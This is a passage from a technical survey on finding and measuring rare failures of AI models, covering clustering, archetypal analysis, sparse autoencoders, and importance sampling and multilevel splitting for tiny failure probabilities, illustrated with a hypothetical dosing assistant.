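A higher silhouette doesn't necessarily mean better clusters. More than half of the pass-or-fail results were missing, because 12 of the models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros raised the silhouette to 0.774, but gave every question from those three benchmarks the same 12 entries, so the clearer separation may come from the missing data. In a second test, on 363 conversation tasks and five models, the silhouette was 0.92. Five pass-or-fail results allow only 32 different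 vectors, so many tasks had to share the same one. The largest cluster contained 162 tasks that every model failed, mostly long conversations. These tasks tested skills as different as handling ambiguity and keeping to a format.

The original failures also look doubtful. Saban's counts imply that all four leading models failed 453 of 500 basic programming problems from one benchmark and 356 of 500 general-knowledge questions from another. Models of this generation normally get most of these right, so a scoring fault seems more likely than a shared weakness. Clustering can't correct such a fault, which may then appear as the largest failure mode.

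The clusters did help profile a new model from very few questions. Saban measured how well a small sample reproduced the ranking of a model's weakest clusters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Fifty questions spread across the clusters scored 0.81, compared with 0.64 for 50 spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 chosen at random. With 100 questions, spreading them across the benchmarks worked about as well as spreading them across the clusters.

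### Choices that can hide a rare mode

The clusters depend on the tester's choice of vector. For the dosing assistant, embedding the questions might group failures by drug, while embedding descriptions of the errors might group them by type of mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. Doing both is often worthwhile, because grouping by drug helps predict where the assistant will fail and grouping by mistake helps repair it.

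She must also decide whether to cluster all cases or only the failures. Domino clusters all cases, which works when errors are common. But if the assistant fails on 1 query in 10,000, a cluster of 10,000 ordinary queries contains about one failure, so failures barely affect the grouping. ProbeLLM and ErrorMap avoid this by grouping only failures, but their clusters then have no successes for calculating a failure rate. For rare failures, it usually makes sense to cluster the failures alone and add successes when testing the descriptions.

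Some algorithms need the number of clusters in advance. *K-means*, for example, places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each case to its nearest centre. If 900 failures form one broad group and 10 dangerous ones lie some distance away, k-means with two centres can either give the 10 their own centre or split the 900 in half. If the large group has a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation σ in its widest direction, splitting it reduces the total by about 570σ². Separating the 10 reduces it by about 10 times their squared distance from the large group's centre, so k-means will separate them only if they are more than about 7.6σ away. Adding more centres may not help, because they may just divide the large group further.

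HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, but the tester sets a minimum cluster size. Suppose that in 10 of 1,000 failures, the model confuses micrograms with milligrams and recommends a thousandfold overdose of an opioid. With a minimum size of 50, these 10 cannot form their own cluster. If they lie close to a large group of milder unit errors, the algorithm may include them in that group, and a description based on the group's central cases won't mention opioids. If they lie further away, the algorithm labels them as noise.

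With a minimum of 5, the algorithm could find the opioid failures, but it would also find more groups that are close together by chance. Huang and colleagues varied the minimum from 3 to 15, along with a second setting that controls density. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the target model. They consider this stable, but changing the settings still often separated a pair or turned at least one of the two failures into noise.

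### Using clusters to look for the worst case

Clustering works best for failures that occur often in the collection. A failure mode with several hundred cases will probably show up under any reasonable settings and provide enough examples to describe it and design a repair. Cluster size is unrelated to severity, though, so a list sorted by size may put the most dangerous mode last or leave it out.

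One remedy is to collect more failures of the rare kind. The tester can start with a single opioid overdose failure, write a few hundred variations of the query, and add the ones that fail to her collection. The opioid cases may then form a cluster, and the variations that don't fail help show what triggers the error. She must leave these extra cases out of any estimate of the failure rate. If she has too many failures to process, she can sample them evenly across drugs so that common drugs don't crowd out the rest.

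She can also take severity into account. The simplest way is to sort the failures by how far each dose exceeds the safe maximum and read the worst 50, whatever cluster they are in. She can also weight the cases, so that 10 overdoses by a factor of 1,000 count as much as 500 mild ones, or use archetypal analysis, which selects extreme points directly. Sorting and weighting both depend on the severity score, so if the score leaves out drug interactions, a lethal combination of two ordinary doses will still look harmless.

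Finally, she should read the failures that HDBSCAN labels as noise, because many of the rare dangers are likely to be there. Huang and colleagues report the share of ProbeLLM's failures labelled as noise for five models, and it ranges from 31.7% to 50.5%. They treat a low share as a sign of quality, which is reasonable for listing common weaknesses. The highest share, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, amounts to about 150 failures, which a person could read in two and a half hours at one minute each. Many will be isolated slips or mistakes by the judge, but one confirmed thousandfold overdose is worth investigating even if no other failure resembles it.

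## Finding extreme cases with archetypal analysis and related methods

Archetypal analysis describes a collection of failures by a few extremes, or *archetypes*, where clustering would use typical members. It treats every other case as a mixture of the archetypes.

Cutler and Breiman introduced the method in *Archetypal Analysis* (1994) because computing time was scarce. Simulating one day of ozone production in the lower atmosphere took about a day, so researchers could simulate only a few days and had to choose them well. A pharmacist who has time to read only 20 of the dosing assistant's 10,000 failures has a similar problem.

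### Mixtures of extremes

In one example, Cutler and Breiman analysed six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, data the army needed to design face masks. They first tried *principal component analysis*, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. The resulting patterns matched no possible head, and some included negative distances between points on the head. Archetypes avoid this problem because each one is a weighted average of real heads.

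To analyse N failures, the tester turns each into a vector, such as an embedding, and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix X. She also chooses the number of archetypes, K. The method then looks for two tables of weights, S and C, that make

X ≈ SCX.

Each row of C gives the weight of every failure in one archetype, so the rows of CX are the archetypes. Each row of S gives the share of every archetype in one failure. The entries of C and S cannot be negative, and each row must sum to one. If a failure's row in S is (0.7, 0.3, 0), its approximation is 70% the first archetype and 30% the second.

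The best S and C minimise the *residual sum of squares*, the total squared distance between the failures and their approximations. The standard algorithm alternates between the two tables:

1. Pick K failures at random as the starting archetypes.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed and find the mixture of them that comes closest to each failure.
3. Hold the shares fixed and adjust each archetype in turn to reduce the residual sum of squares.
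4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sum barely falls.

The sum never rises, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Cutler and Breiman measured how often this happens by running the algorithm from 500 random starts in each of several settings. On the head data, every start reached the best solution with two archetypes, but 73% of starts missed it with five. In every setting, at least one of the first five starts found the best solution. On data as small as theirs (at most 330 cases), running a few dozen starts and keeping the best result takes little compute.

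*A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no agreed rule for choosing K, the number of archetypes. Analysts usually look at how much each extra archetype reduces the error, and check whether the archetypes reappear in repeated runs or in resampled data. Resampling is a poor check for rare failures because a standard resample, which draws N cases with replacement from the original N, leaves out any given case about 37% of the time. An archetype that rests on one real and dangerous failure will therefore look unstable.

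### Why archetypes lie at the edge

The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Cutler and Breiman proved that with only one archetype (K = 1), the best choice is the average of the data. When K is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of data points on the hull's boundary, some best set of K archetypes lies entirely on that boundary.

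If an archetype lies strictly inside the hull, moving it directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary can't make the fit worse. The archetypes still enclose everything they enclosed before, so no failure is further from its nearest mixture than it was.

K-means fits the same formula, X ≈ SCX, as Alcacer and colleagues point out, but each row of S must have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every case belongs wholly to one centre. Because a case can't be a mixture of centres, the best place for a centre is in the middle of its cases.

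An archetype on the boundary is not necessarily the worst case on the measure the tester cares about. Cutler and Breiman also analysed 330 days of air-pollution data from the Los Angeles basin, with nine measurements per day. One of their three archetypes resembled a hot summer day. Its ozone level was at the 92nd percentile, so about 26 of the 330 days had more ozone. Similarly, an archetype of overdoses in children could contain a smaller overdose than many of the failures it represents.

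Archetypes can also be hard to interpret, because the average of two embeddings doesn't correspond to any transcript that a pharmacist could read. *Archetypoid analysis* solves this by requiring each row of C to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every archetype is a real case. An archetypoid can lie inside the hull, because the best real case is not always on the boundary.

The usual algorithm for archetypoids tries replacing each chosen case with each unchosen one. With 10 archetypoids and 10,000 failures, that gives 99,900 possible swaps per round, and the algorithm must compute new mixtures for each. Alcacer and colleagues recommend the method only where the archetypes must be real cases, for example because experts need to inspect them. Testers do need to inspect real transcripts, but a tester with too many failures for this algorithm could instead run ordinary archetypal analysis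 and read the cases with the largest weights in C.

### Ten failures among ten thousand

Suppose each of the assistant's 10,000 failures is a point in two dimensions. Of these, 9,990 are mild overdoses, spread evenly along the line from (0, 0) to (10, 0). The other ten are severe opioid overdoses, all at (5, 8).

K-means gives the ten opioid overdoses their own centre only if this reduces the total squared distance more than adding another centre to the line of mild overdoses. With k centres spread along the line, the mild overdoses contribute about 83,250/k² to the total. Leaving the opioid overdoses without a centre adds about 10 × 8² = 640. A sixth centre would reduce the total by about 1,020 if placed on the line and about 640 if placed on the opioid overdoses, so it goes to the line. A seventh would reduce it by 614 on the line and 636 on the opioid overdoses. K-means therefore isolates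 the opioid overdoses only at seven clusters, after dividing the mild ones into six arbitrary segments. With one opioid overdose instead of ten, it would take 15 clusters.

Three archetypes, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 8), are enough to express every failure as an exact mixture, so the residual sum of squares is zero. The same three would be best even if there were only one failure at (5, 8), because the residual would still be zero.

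This example favours archetypal analysis, because the mild overdoses vary in only one direction. Suppose instead that they fill a rectangle 10 units long and 3.5 wide, and the ten opioid overdoses are 8 units above its centre. The best three archetypes now all describe the rectangle. The best four are at its corners, and the only remaining squared error is the 640 from the ten opioid overdoses. The opioid overdoses get an archetype only when there are five archetypes.

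Real embeddings vary in hundreds of directions, and with that many dimensions a large share of the cases can lie on the boundary of the convex hull. Being on the boundary then no longer distinguishes a case much. Archetypal analysis has to choose among these cases by total squared error, so a rare group competes with large ones much as in k-means.

One safeguard is to read the failures that the archetypes approximate worst. With four archetypes at the corners of the rectangle, these are the ten opioid overdoses. Cutler and Breiman's algorithm similarly replaces a redundant archetype with the case that the archetypes approximate worst.

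### Harmless extremes and dangerous ordinary cases

Archetypal analysis does not account for harm unless the tester encodes it in the vectors. If the ten points at (5, 8) were garbled transcripts in which the assistant repeated one word, the method would pick them just as readily as transcripts about opioid overdoses. Cutler and Breiman warn that the procedure can be sensitive to outliers for this reason.

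Statisticians have since developed robust versions that reduce the influence of outlying cases. These can do more harm than good when a tester is looking for rare dangers, because they would give less weight to ten opioid overdoses just as they would to ten garbled transcripts. It is usually better to run the ordinary version, read the cases behind each archetype, delete any garbled ones, and run it again.

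Conversely, archetypal analysis can miss a dangerous failure that looks ordinary. Suppose the assistant recommends a lethal dose in the same wording as its mild overdoses, which puts the failure at (5, 0). This point is on the edge of the hull, midway between the corners at (0, 0) and (10, 0), so it is an equal mixture of those two archetypes. The best three archetypes never include it. A fourth could land there, but only by chance, since the fit is already perfect without it.

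Adding severity as another coordinate can fix this. The tester could use the base-10 logarithm of the stated dose divided by the safe maximum. If every mild overdose is twice the safe maximum, its extra coordinate is about 0.3. If the lethal dose at (5, 0) and the opioid overdoses are all a thousand times the safe maximum, their extra coordinate is 3. The lethal dose now sticks out from the edge of the hull and is one of the four points needed for a perfect fit.

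The scale of the new severity coordinate affects which archetypes the method finds. Multiplying the coordinate by 10 makes errors in severity count 100 times as much in the residual sum of squares. If the tester gives severity too little weight, the archetypes will again reflect variation in wording and miss the dangerous case. If she gives it far too much, they will mostly separate high doses from low ones and show little about other differences between the failures.

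### Grouping only the severe cases

The 50 most severe failures may all be versions of one error. If the tester scores several kinds of harm separately, she can keep only the severe failures and still sort them into kinds:

1. Score each failure for each kind of harm, on comparable scales. One way is to use 1 divided by the share of failures that are at least as severe, so that a failure among the worst 1% scores 100.
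2. Calculate the overall size of each failure's scores, such as the square root of the sum of their squares, and keep only failures above a threshold.
3. Divide each remaining failure's scores by its size. This leaves its *direction*, which gives the proportions of the different harms.
4. Cluster the directions, for example with k-means.

Suppose the tester scores overdoses and missed drug interactions, and sets the threshold at 10.

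| Failure | Overdose | Missed interaction | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 12.0 | (1.00, 0.08) |
| B | 30 | 3 | 30.1 | (1.00, 0.10) |
| C | 1 | 14 | 14.0 | (0.07, 1.00) |
| D | 11 | 11 | 15.6 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| E | 4 | 3 | 5.0 | below threshold |

A and B are almost pure overdoses and have nearly the same direction, although B is much more severe. Clustering the raw scores could separate A from B, because A is 18 units from B but only 10 from D. Clustering the directions puts A and B together and keeps D separate as a different kind of failure, in which both harms are severe.

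Removing the milder failures first also prevents k-means from splitting a large mild group, as it did with the 9,990 mild overdoses. However, it leaves few cases. The worst 2% of 1,000 failures is only 20 cases, and a group of three among them could easily be a coincidence. A lower threshold keeps more cases but includes moderate failures, which may combine the harms in different proportions from the most severe ones. The tester can try several thresholds and focus on groups that persist. Choosing a threshold for forecasts based on extreme value distributions involves the same trade-off.

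### How dimension reduction can delete a rare failure

Embeddings are long vectors, so testers often shorten them with principal component analysis before clustering the cases or looking for archetypes. This keeps the directions with the most variance and drops the rest. Rare failures add very little variance, even when they are extreme, so the dropped directions may include the ones that distinguish them.

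In the example with 9,990 mild overdoses on a line, the variance is about 8.3 along the line and 0.064 at right angles to it, so the direction of the line accounts for 99.2% of the variance. Even a tester who keeps 99% of the variance would keep only that direction. All ten opioid overdoses would then be at 5, among the mild ones, and no later analysis of the shortened vectors could distinguish them from the mild ones.

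In general, a group that makes up a small share p of the cases and lies at distance d from the rest adds about

p × d²

to the variance. If the tester includes successful answers in the analysis and 1 in 100,000 answers is a dangerous failure, those failures would have to be about 316 units away to add as much variance as an ordinary direction with a standard deviation of 1.

Alcacer and colleagues mention research in which archetypal analysis gave similar results with and without this kind of reduction. This supports using the reduction to describe a dataset as a whole, but two analyses could agree closely overall even if one had lost ten cases in 10,000.

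The tester can easily check for this loss by calculating how far each original vector lies from its reduced version and reading the cases with the largest distances. In the example, the distance is about 8 for the opioid overdoses and almost zero for the rest. She can also leave the severity score out of the reduction and add it to the reduced vectors afterwards.

### Archetypes of a model's answers

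There is little evidence on whether archetypes help find rare failures of AI models. Researchers have applied them to models' answers and internal activity, but for other purposes. The case for using them to find rare failures therefore rests mainly on geometry and on experience with other kinds of data.

The use closest to failure-finding is detecting *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false answers. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each question, embedded them, reduced each embedding to 15 dimensions and fitted 16 archetypes. Since 20 points can vary in at most 19 dimensions, reducing them to 15 probably lost little information.

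Phillips and colleagues then calculated the volume of the archetypes' convex hull. The volume is small when the answers all mean much the same thing and tends to be large when they contradict each other, in which case the method flags the model's usual answer as a likely hallucination. They justify this with a theorem about entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of any distribution inside the hull is at most the logarithm of the hull's volume, and equals it only if the distribution is uniform. A small volume therefore means the answers must be similar, but a large one doesn't guarantee that they differ.

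They compared the volume with three other measures of uncertainty on four models and five benchmarks, one of which tested for ambiguous questions instead of false answers. Such detectors are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case (here, usually a hallucination) above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The volume scored between 55% and 82% and was the best of the four measures in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Its largest lead was under 5 points, and its largest deficit was over 9.

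On the two medical benchmarks, the volume had the highest AUROC in only four of eight comparisons, although Phillips and colleagues claim superior results on medical questions. Its F1 score, which depends on the chosen cut-off, was the highest or tied for highest in six of the eight.

The archetypes may not contribute much. On one general-knowledge benchmark, the AUROC was 75.3% whether the researchers used 4, 8, 12 or 16 archetypes. This suggests a rough measure of how widely the answers spread would work about as well.

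The team also used archetypes to choose the most reliable of the 20 answers. They scored an answer as suspicious if it was isolated, far from the average answer, or dependent on an archetype that few other answers used. On the questions in one medical benchmark that had received both true and false answers, choosing the least suspicious answer lowered the hallucination rate by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. A simpler score, based on how similar each answer is to the others, lowered it by 4 to 9 points.

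This method relies on false answers being unusual. When at most half of the answers to a question were false, the false ones were more isolated and depended more on rarely used archetypes. The pattern reversed when more than three quarters were false, so a tester who treated extreme answers as failures would flag true answers instead.

The method cannot detect an error that a model makes consistently. If all 20 answers state the same dangerous dose, as they might in the trigger deployment, the hull has almost no volume, so the method treats the answer as reliable. In practice, Phillips and colleagues found that all 20 sampled answers were false in about half of the cases where a model's usual answer was false.

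The study also does not cover rare failures like those in the uniform deployment. In several of its test sets, half of the usual answers were hallucinations by design. If a query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 20 answers has a 0.2% chance of containing the failure, and analysing a batch that doesn't contain the failure cannot reveal it.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

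The other use concerns a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction represents a concept, such as a drug name or a refusal. The dictionary might then show what was happening inside the model when it made a mistake.

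Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts often learn quite different dictionaries, so a concept that appears in one may be an accident of training. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed requiring every dictionary entry to lie in the convex hull of the data, as archetypes do. They reported that this made dictionaries for image models significantly more stable, and that a slightly relaxed version approximated the activations as well as the best existing methods.

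*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability to how the dictionaries were initialised. In the original experiments, every run started with the same dictionary, a set of reference points that k-means chose from the activations. The similarity between dictionaries after training therefore doesn't show that training made them more similar.

To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same shared start. They measured the distance between the dictionaries from two runs, where 0 means identical.

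| | Image model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same start, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. When the researchers gave the archetypal version random starts on the language model, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For the ordinary version, it fell to 0.17 in the same amount of training, so the archetypal requirement slowed convergence in this test. The requirement also made the approximation worse. The archetypal autoencoder explained 76% of the variance in the language model's activations, compared with 94% for the ordinary autoencoder with a random start.

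Their second criticism is that the distance measure compares dictionary entries by the angle between them, measured from zero. If all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, even quite different entries have similar angles. Before correction, the reference points had an average cosine similarity of 0.36 in the language model and 0.30 in the image model, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting the average activation reduced both to about zero. *Archetypal SAE* describes a step that would have fixed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the published code.

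The evidence against the archetypal requirement is also narrow. Brzozowski and Chung used only photographs of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, and they didn't vary the training settings. The requirement might still help in other models or with longer training.

Even then, it is doubtful that these dictionaries would be good at finding extreme cases. Alcacer and colleagues point out that the reference points are the centres of clusters, and that the requirement limits how far out the entries can lie but does not push them towards the edge. An unusual activation that k-means had averaged into a large cluster would have no reference point of its own.

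## Estimating very small failure probabilities across inputs

Clusters and archetypes describe failures that a tester has already collected, but they don't show how often those failures occur. If the dosing assistant fails on 1 query in a million, measuring that rate to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 100 million queries. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can require thousands of times fewer, but the tester needs some idea of where the failures are, or a score that can guide the search towards them. Both methods can also give a badly wrong answer that looks precise.

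### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws queries from a *proposal distribution*, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of query x in the query distribution and q(x) its probability in the proposal distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if the assistant fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum over all queries

P = Σ p(x) · f(x).

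Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x),

which is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x) over queries drawn from q. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the query's *weight*. The tester draws n queries from q, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n.

Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is about a mixture of anaesthetics, the assistant gives a dangerous dose for 1% of these, and it never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then 1 in a million. The tester builds a proposal distribution in which half of the queries are about mixtures. Each mixture query is now 5,000 times as common as before, so its weight is 0.0002. Among 10,000 draws, about 5,000 are about mixtures and 50 of those fail, which gives an estimate of

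50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1 in a million.

With 50 failures, the relative error is about 14%. Direct sampling would need 50 million queries to see as many.

The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failing queries, in proportion to how common they are. Every weight would then equal P, so a single draw would give P exactly. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing P, but a search for failures can help approximate it. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method, as long as the tester can calculate the weights.

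That condition is hard to meet with real traffic, because nobody knows the probability that a user will word a query in one exact way. In the anaesthetic example, the tester only needed to know what share of queries are about mixtures, because she did not change the wording within each group. For finer changes, she could have a language model write the queries, since it assigns a probability to every text it produces. The estimate would then apply to that model's queries, which may differ from those of real users.

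### When the proposal misses a region

Now suppose the assistant has two kinds of failure. It gives dangerous doses for anaesthetic mixtures in 3 of every million queries and for patients with kidney disease in 7 of every million, so the true failure rate is 10 in a million. The tester's red team found only the failures on anaesthetic mixtures, so her proposal distribution never produces a query about kidney disease. Her estimate will be close to 3 in a million, however many queries she draws.

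The estimate will also look very precise. If half of her draws are failures, each with a weight of 6 in a million, then 10,000 draws give a standard error of 1% of the estimate and a 95% interval of 2.94 to 3.06 in a million. The interval measures only how much the estimate would vary if she repeated the test with the same proposal distribution, so it does not reflect the 70% of failures missing from the estimate.

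Importance sampling is right on average only if the proposal distribution can produce every query that fails. The tester can meet this condition by taking 10% of her draws from the ordinary query distribution, but hardly any single test will then give an estimate close to the true rate. Only about 1,000 of her 10,000 draws are ordinary queries, and the chance that they include a kidney failure is 0.7%. In the other 99.3% of tests, her estimate is still about 3 in a million. When a kidney failure does turn up, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1,000 in a million, which is 100 times too high.

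A separate direct sample is a better check. A sample of about 430,000 ordinary queries has a 95% chance of including at least one kidney failure. That sample is too small to measure the rate well, but one failure of a kind that the proposal distribution cannot produce would show that the estimate is too low.

Another response is to estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to do this and tests it on a driving algorithm. A neural network is trained on failing and safe cases to mark out a region large enough to contain all the failures. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region. Since the region also contains safe cases, the result is too high, but the tester at least knows the direction of the error. The guarantee depends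 on assumptions about the shape of the failure region. For a car, it may be reasonable to assume that a situation that causes a crash would also cause one at a shorter distance. It is hard to think of an equally safe assumption about the wording of a query.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't need a proposal distribution that already favours failures. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) explains the idea with coin flips. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of about 1 in a million, but each further head has a probability of one half. In general, if F₁ is a fairly common event, F₂ a rarer event within it, and so on up to the failure event Fₘ, then

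P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁).

For the dosing assistant, the events can be increasingly large overdoses:

1. Draw 1,000 queries from the query distribution and score each by the stated dose divided by the safe maximum.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top 100 queries reach.
3. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 queries again.
4. Change the copies at random, without letting any of them fall below the level.
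5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches the dose that counts as a failure.

If the failure rate is 1 in a million, this takes six levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth. With 1,000 independent queries per level, the squared relative error of each level's estimate is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. These sum to about 0.054 over six levels, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. Direct sampling would need 18.5 million queries for the same precision, while this procedure uses about 101,000 even if step 4 tries 20 changes to every query. A failure ten times rarer would add one level to the procedure but multiply the queries needed for direct sampling by ten.

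The 23% is an ideal figure because it assumes that the 1,000 queries at each level are independent. Right after step 3 they are far from independent, since each survivor has about ten identical copies. The changes in step 4, called *refresh moves*, are meant to make the copies different. A move might swap the drug or alter the patient's age. The program rejects the new query if it scores below the current level. Otherwise, it always accepts a query that is more common than the old one, but accepts one that is a tenth as common only one time in ten. (This rule applies if a move and its reverse are equally likely; if they aren't, the program adjusts for the difference.) After enough moves, the copies resemble a fresh random sample of the queries above that level.

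If the moves are too small or too few, many copies stay near their common ancestor. If 1,000 queries then gave only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error would double to 46%.

Splitting can also miss a region. It works when mild overdoses lead gradually to severe ones. If the assistant gives a lethal dose whenever a query contains one exact string, but a normal dose when even one character is wrong, the score doesn't rise as queries get closer to the string. Splitting will then follow its levels to other failures, and the estimate will leave this one out.

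### Importance sampling on small language models

To test how well importance sampling works on language models, Wu and Hilton needed very rare events whose true probabilities they could measure. They used small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 random tokens from eight distributions, such as Python code, Spanish words and hexadecimal digits. A failure occurred when the model gave one chosen token the highest score as the next token. The chosen tokens were not harmful, but this definition leaves no borderline cases, and the models were small enough to measure the true probabilities by running them on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution.

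The researchers then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, usually 256 tokens for each distribution and model. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model calls. Direct sampling would rarely find even one example of a given token in that many calls.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* calculates how much each token, at each position, raises the target token's score on average. It then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those that give the target token a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from GCG, the gradient-guided attack.

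The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs, without searching for a failing input. *Gaussian logit difference* fits a bell-shaped curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate how often the target token would score highest. *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits each final activation vector into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines each first part with every second part, so 65,000 real vectors yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It estimates the failure probability as the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

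If the true probability is P and the estimate is E, the study's error measure is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1.

This is zero for a perfect estimate. It was 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high but 6.7 for one ten times too low, so it penalises underestimates more. The averages over the eight distributions were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
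| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk gained an advantage as the models grew. Wu and Hilton suggest this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the best methods were not very accurate. An estimator that was always 11 times too high, or always 3.8 times too low, would score about 1.48. Performance also varied with the inputs. On the four-layer model, the random walk scored 0.55 on a pattern-completion prompt but 2.19 on Spanish words.

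These results are more favourable than a tester should expect in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the error measure infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The formula includes an added constant, which turns a zero into a small positive number. A tester estimating an unknown probability has no known probabilities to fit such a formula to.

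### Splitting in activation space

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, uses the same models and inputs but drops the adjustment and uses an error measure that remains finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, both importance sampling methods did much worse. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that produced the target, so they estimated a probability of zero.

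Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's final activations instead of its text. Text is awkward for splitting because changing one token can alter the output completely. Activations are continuous, so a program can change them slightly. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 65,000 ordinary inputs and fit a probability distribution to the final activations.
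2. Take 2,000 activation vectors and score each by how far the target token is ahead of, or behind, its strongest rival.
3. Keep the top 40%, copy them back up to 2,000, and try 900 small random moves on each. The moves drift towards activations that are common under the fitted distribution, and the program rejects any that fall below the current level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target token is in the lead.

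If 40% survive each level, estimating a probability of 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels. Only the model's last step has to run for each move, but the method still took 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition, and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance sampling methods.

The estimate depends heavily on the fitted distribution, especially on how likely extreme activations are under it. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens with the hexadecimal inputs. With a bell-shaped distribution, in which extremes are very rare, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the distribution from their main experiments, which allows more extremes, one of the 12 was that far too low. The choice of distribution made much less difference on two other kinds of input. The method can also count activations that no actual text would produce.

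Repeated runs did not reveal these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times for the same token, the results typically agreed to within about 25%. But the errors varied between tokens by factors of 5 to over 1,000, depending on the model and inputs. Run-to-run variation accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variation in error. As in the example of the missed kidney failures, a tester who judged the estimate by its repeatability would be far too confident.

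### How the penalty changes the best method

The best method on this benchmark depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a probability than to overestimate it. For example, a hypothetical *cautious* method always gives an estimate ten times too high, while a hypothetical *erratic* method is exactly right for nine tokens out of ten and 1,000 times too low for the tenth.

One way to treat overestimates and underestimates equally is to square the number of powers of ten by which an estimate is off. By this measure, the erratic method is better, with an average error of 0.9 compared with 1 for the cautious method. By Wu and Hilton's measure, the cautious method scores 1.4 and the erratic method scores 99, because its one large underestimate has an error of 992, which is averaged over ten tokens.

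Something similar happened in the experiments. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting is closer to the truth on average but occasionally gives an estimate that is far too low. Parulekar and Liu report these average losses, where lower is better and only figures with the same penalty are comparable:

| Penalty and method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
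|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Equal: quadratic decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Higher for underestimates: splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |
| Higher for underestimates: quadratic decomposition | 8 | 2,020 | 860 |

The importance sampling methods did worse than both under either penalty, because zero is the largest possible underestimate.

For a lethal overdose, the higher penalty for underestimates seems right, because overlooking the danger is much worse than a false alarm. But a method that usually overestimates doesn't provide a reliable upper bound. On the two-layer model, about 90% of quadratic decomposition's loss of 2,020 came from the hexadecimal inputs, which suggests that it badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens there. A method whose errors grow with rarity is also less useful for deciding which of two rare failures to fix first.

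The ranking under equal penalties is less certain than it appears in the table. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its "true" value has a relative error of about 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat quadratic decomposition on every model, and its advantage was mostly on the rarest of the remaining tokens.

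### Learning a score from examples

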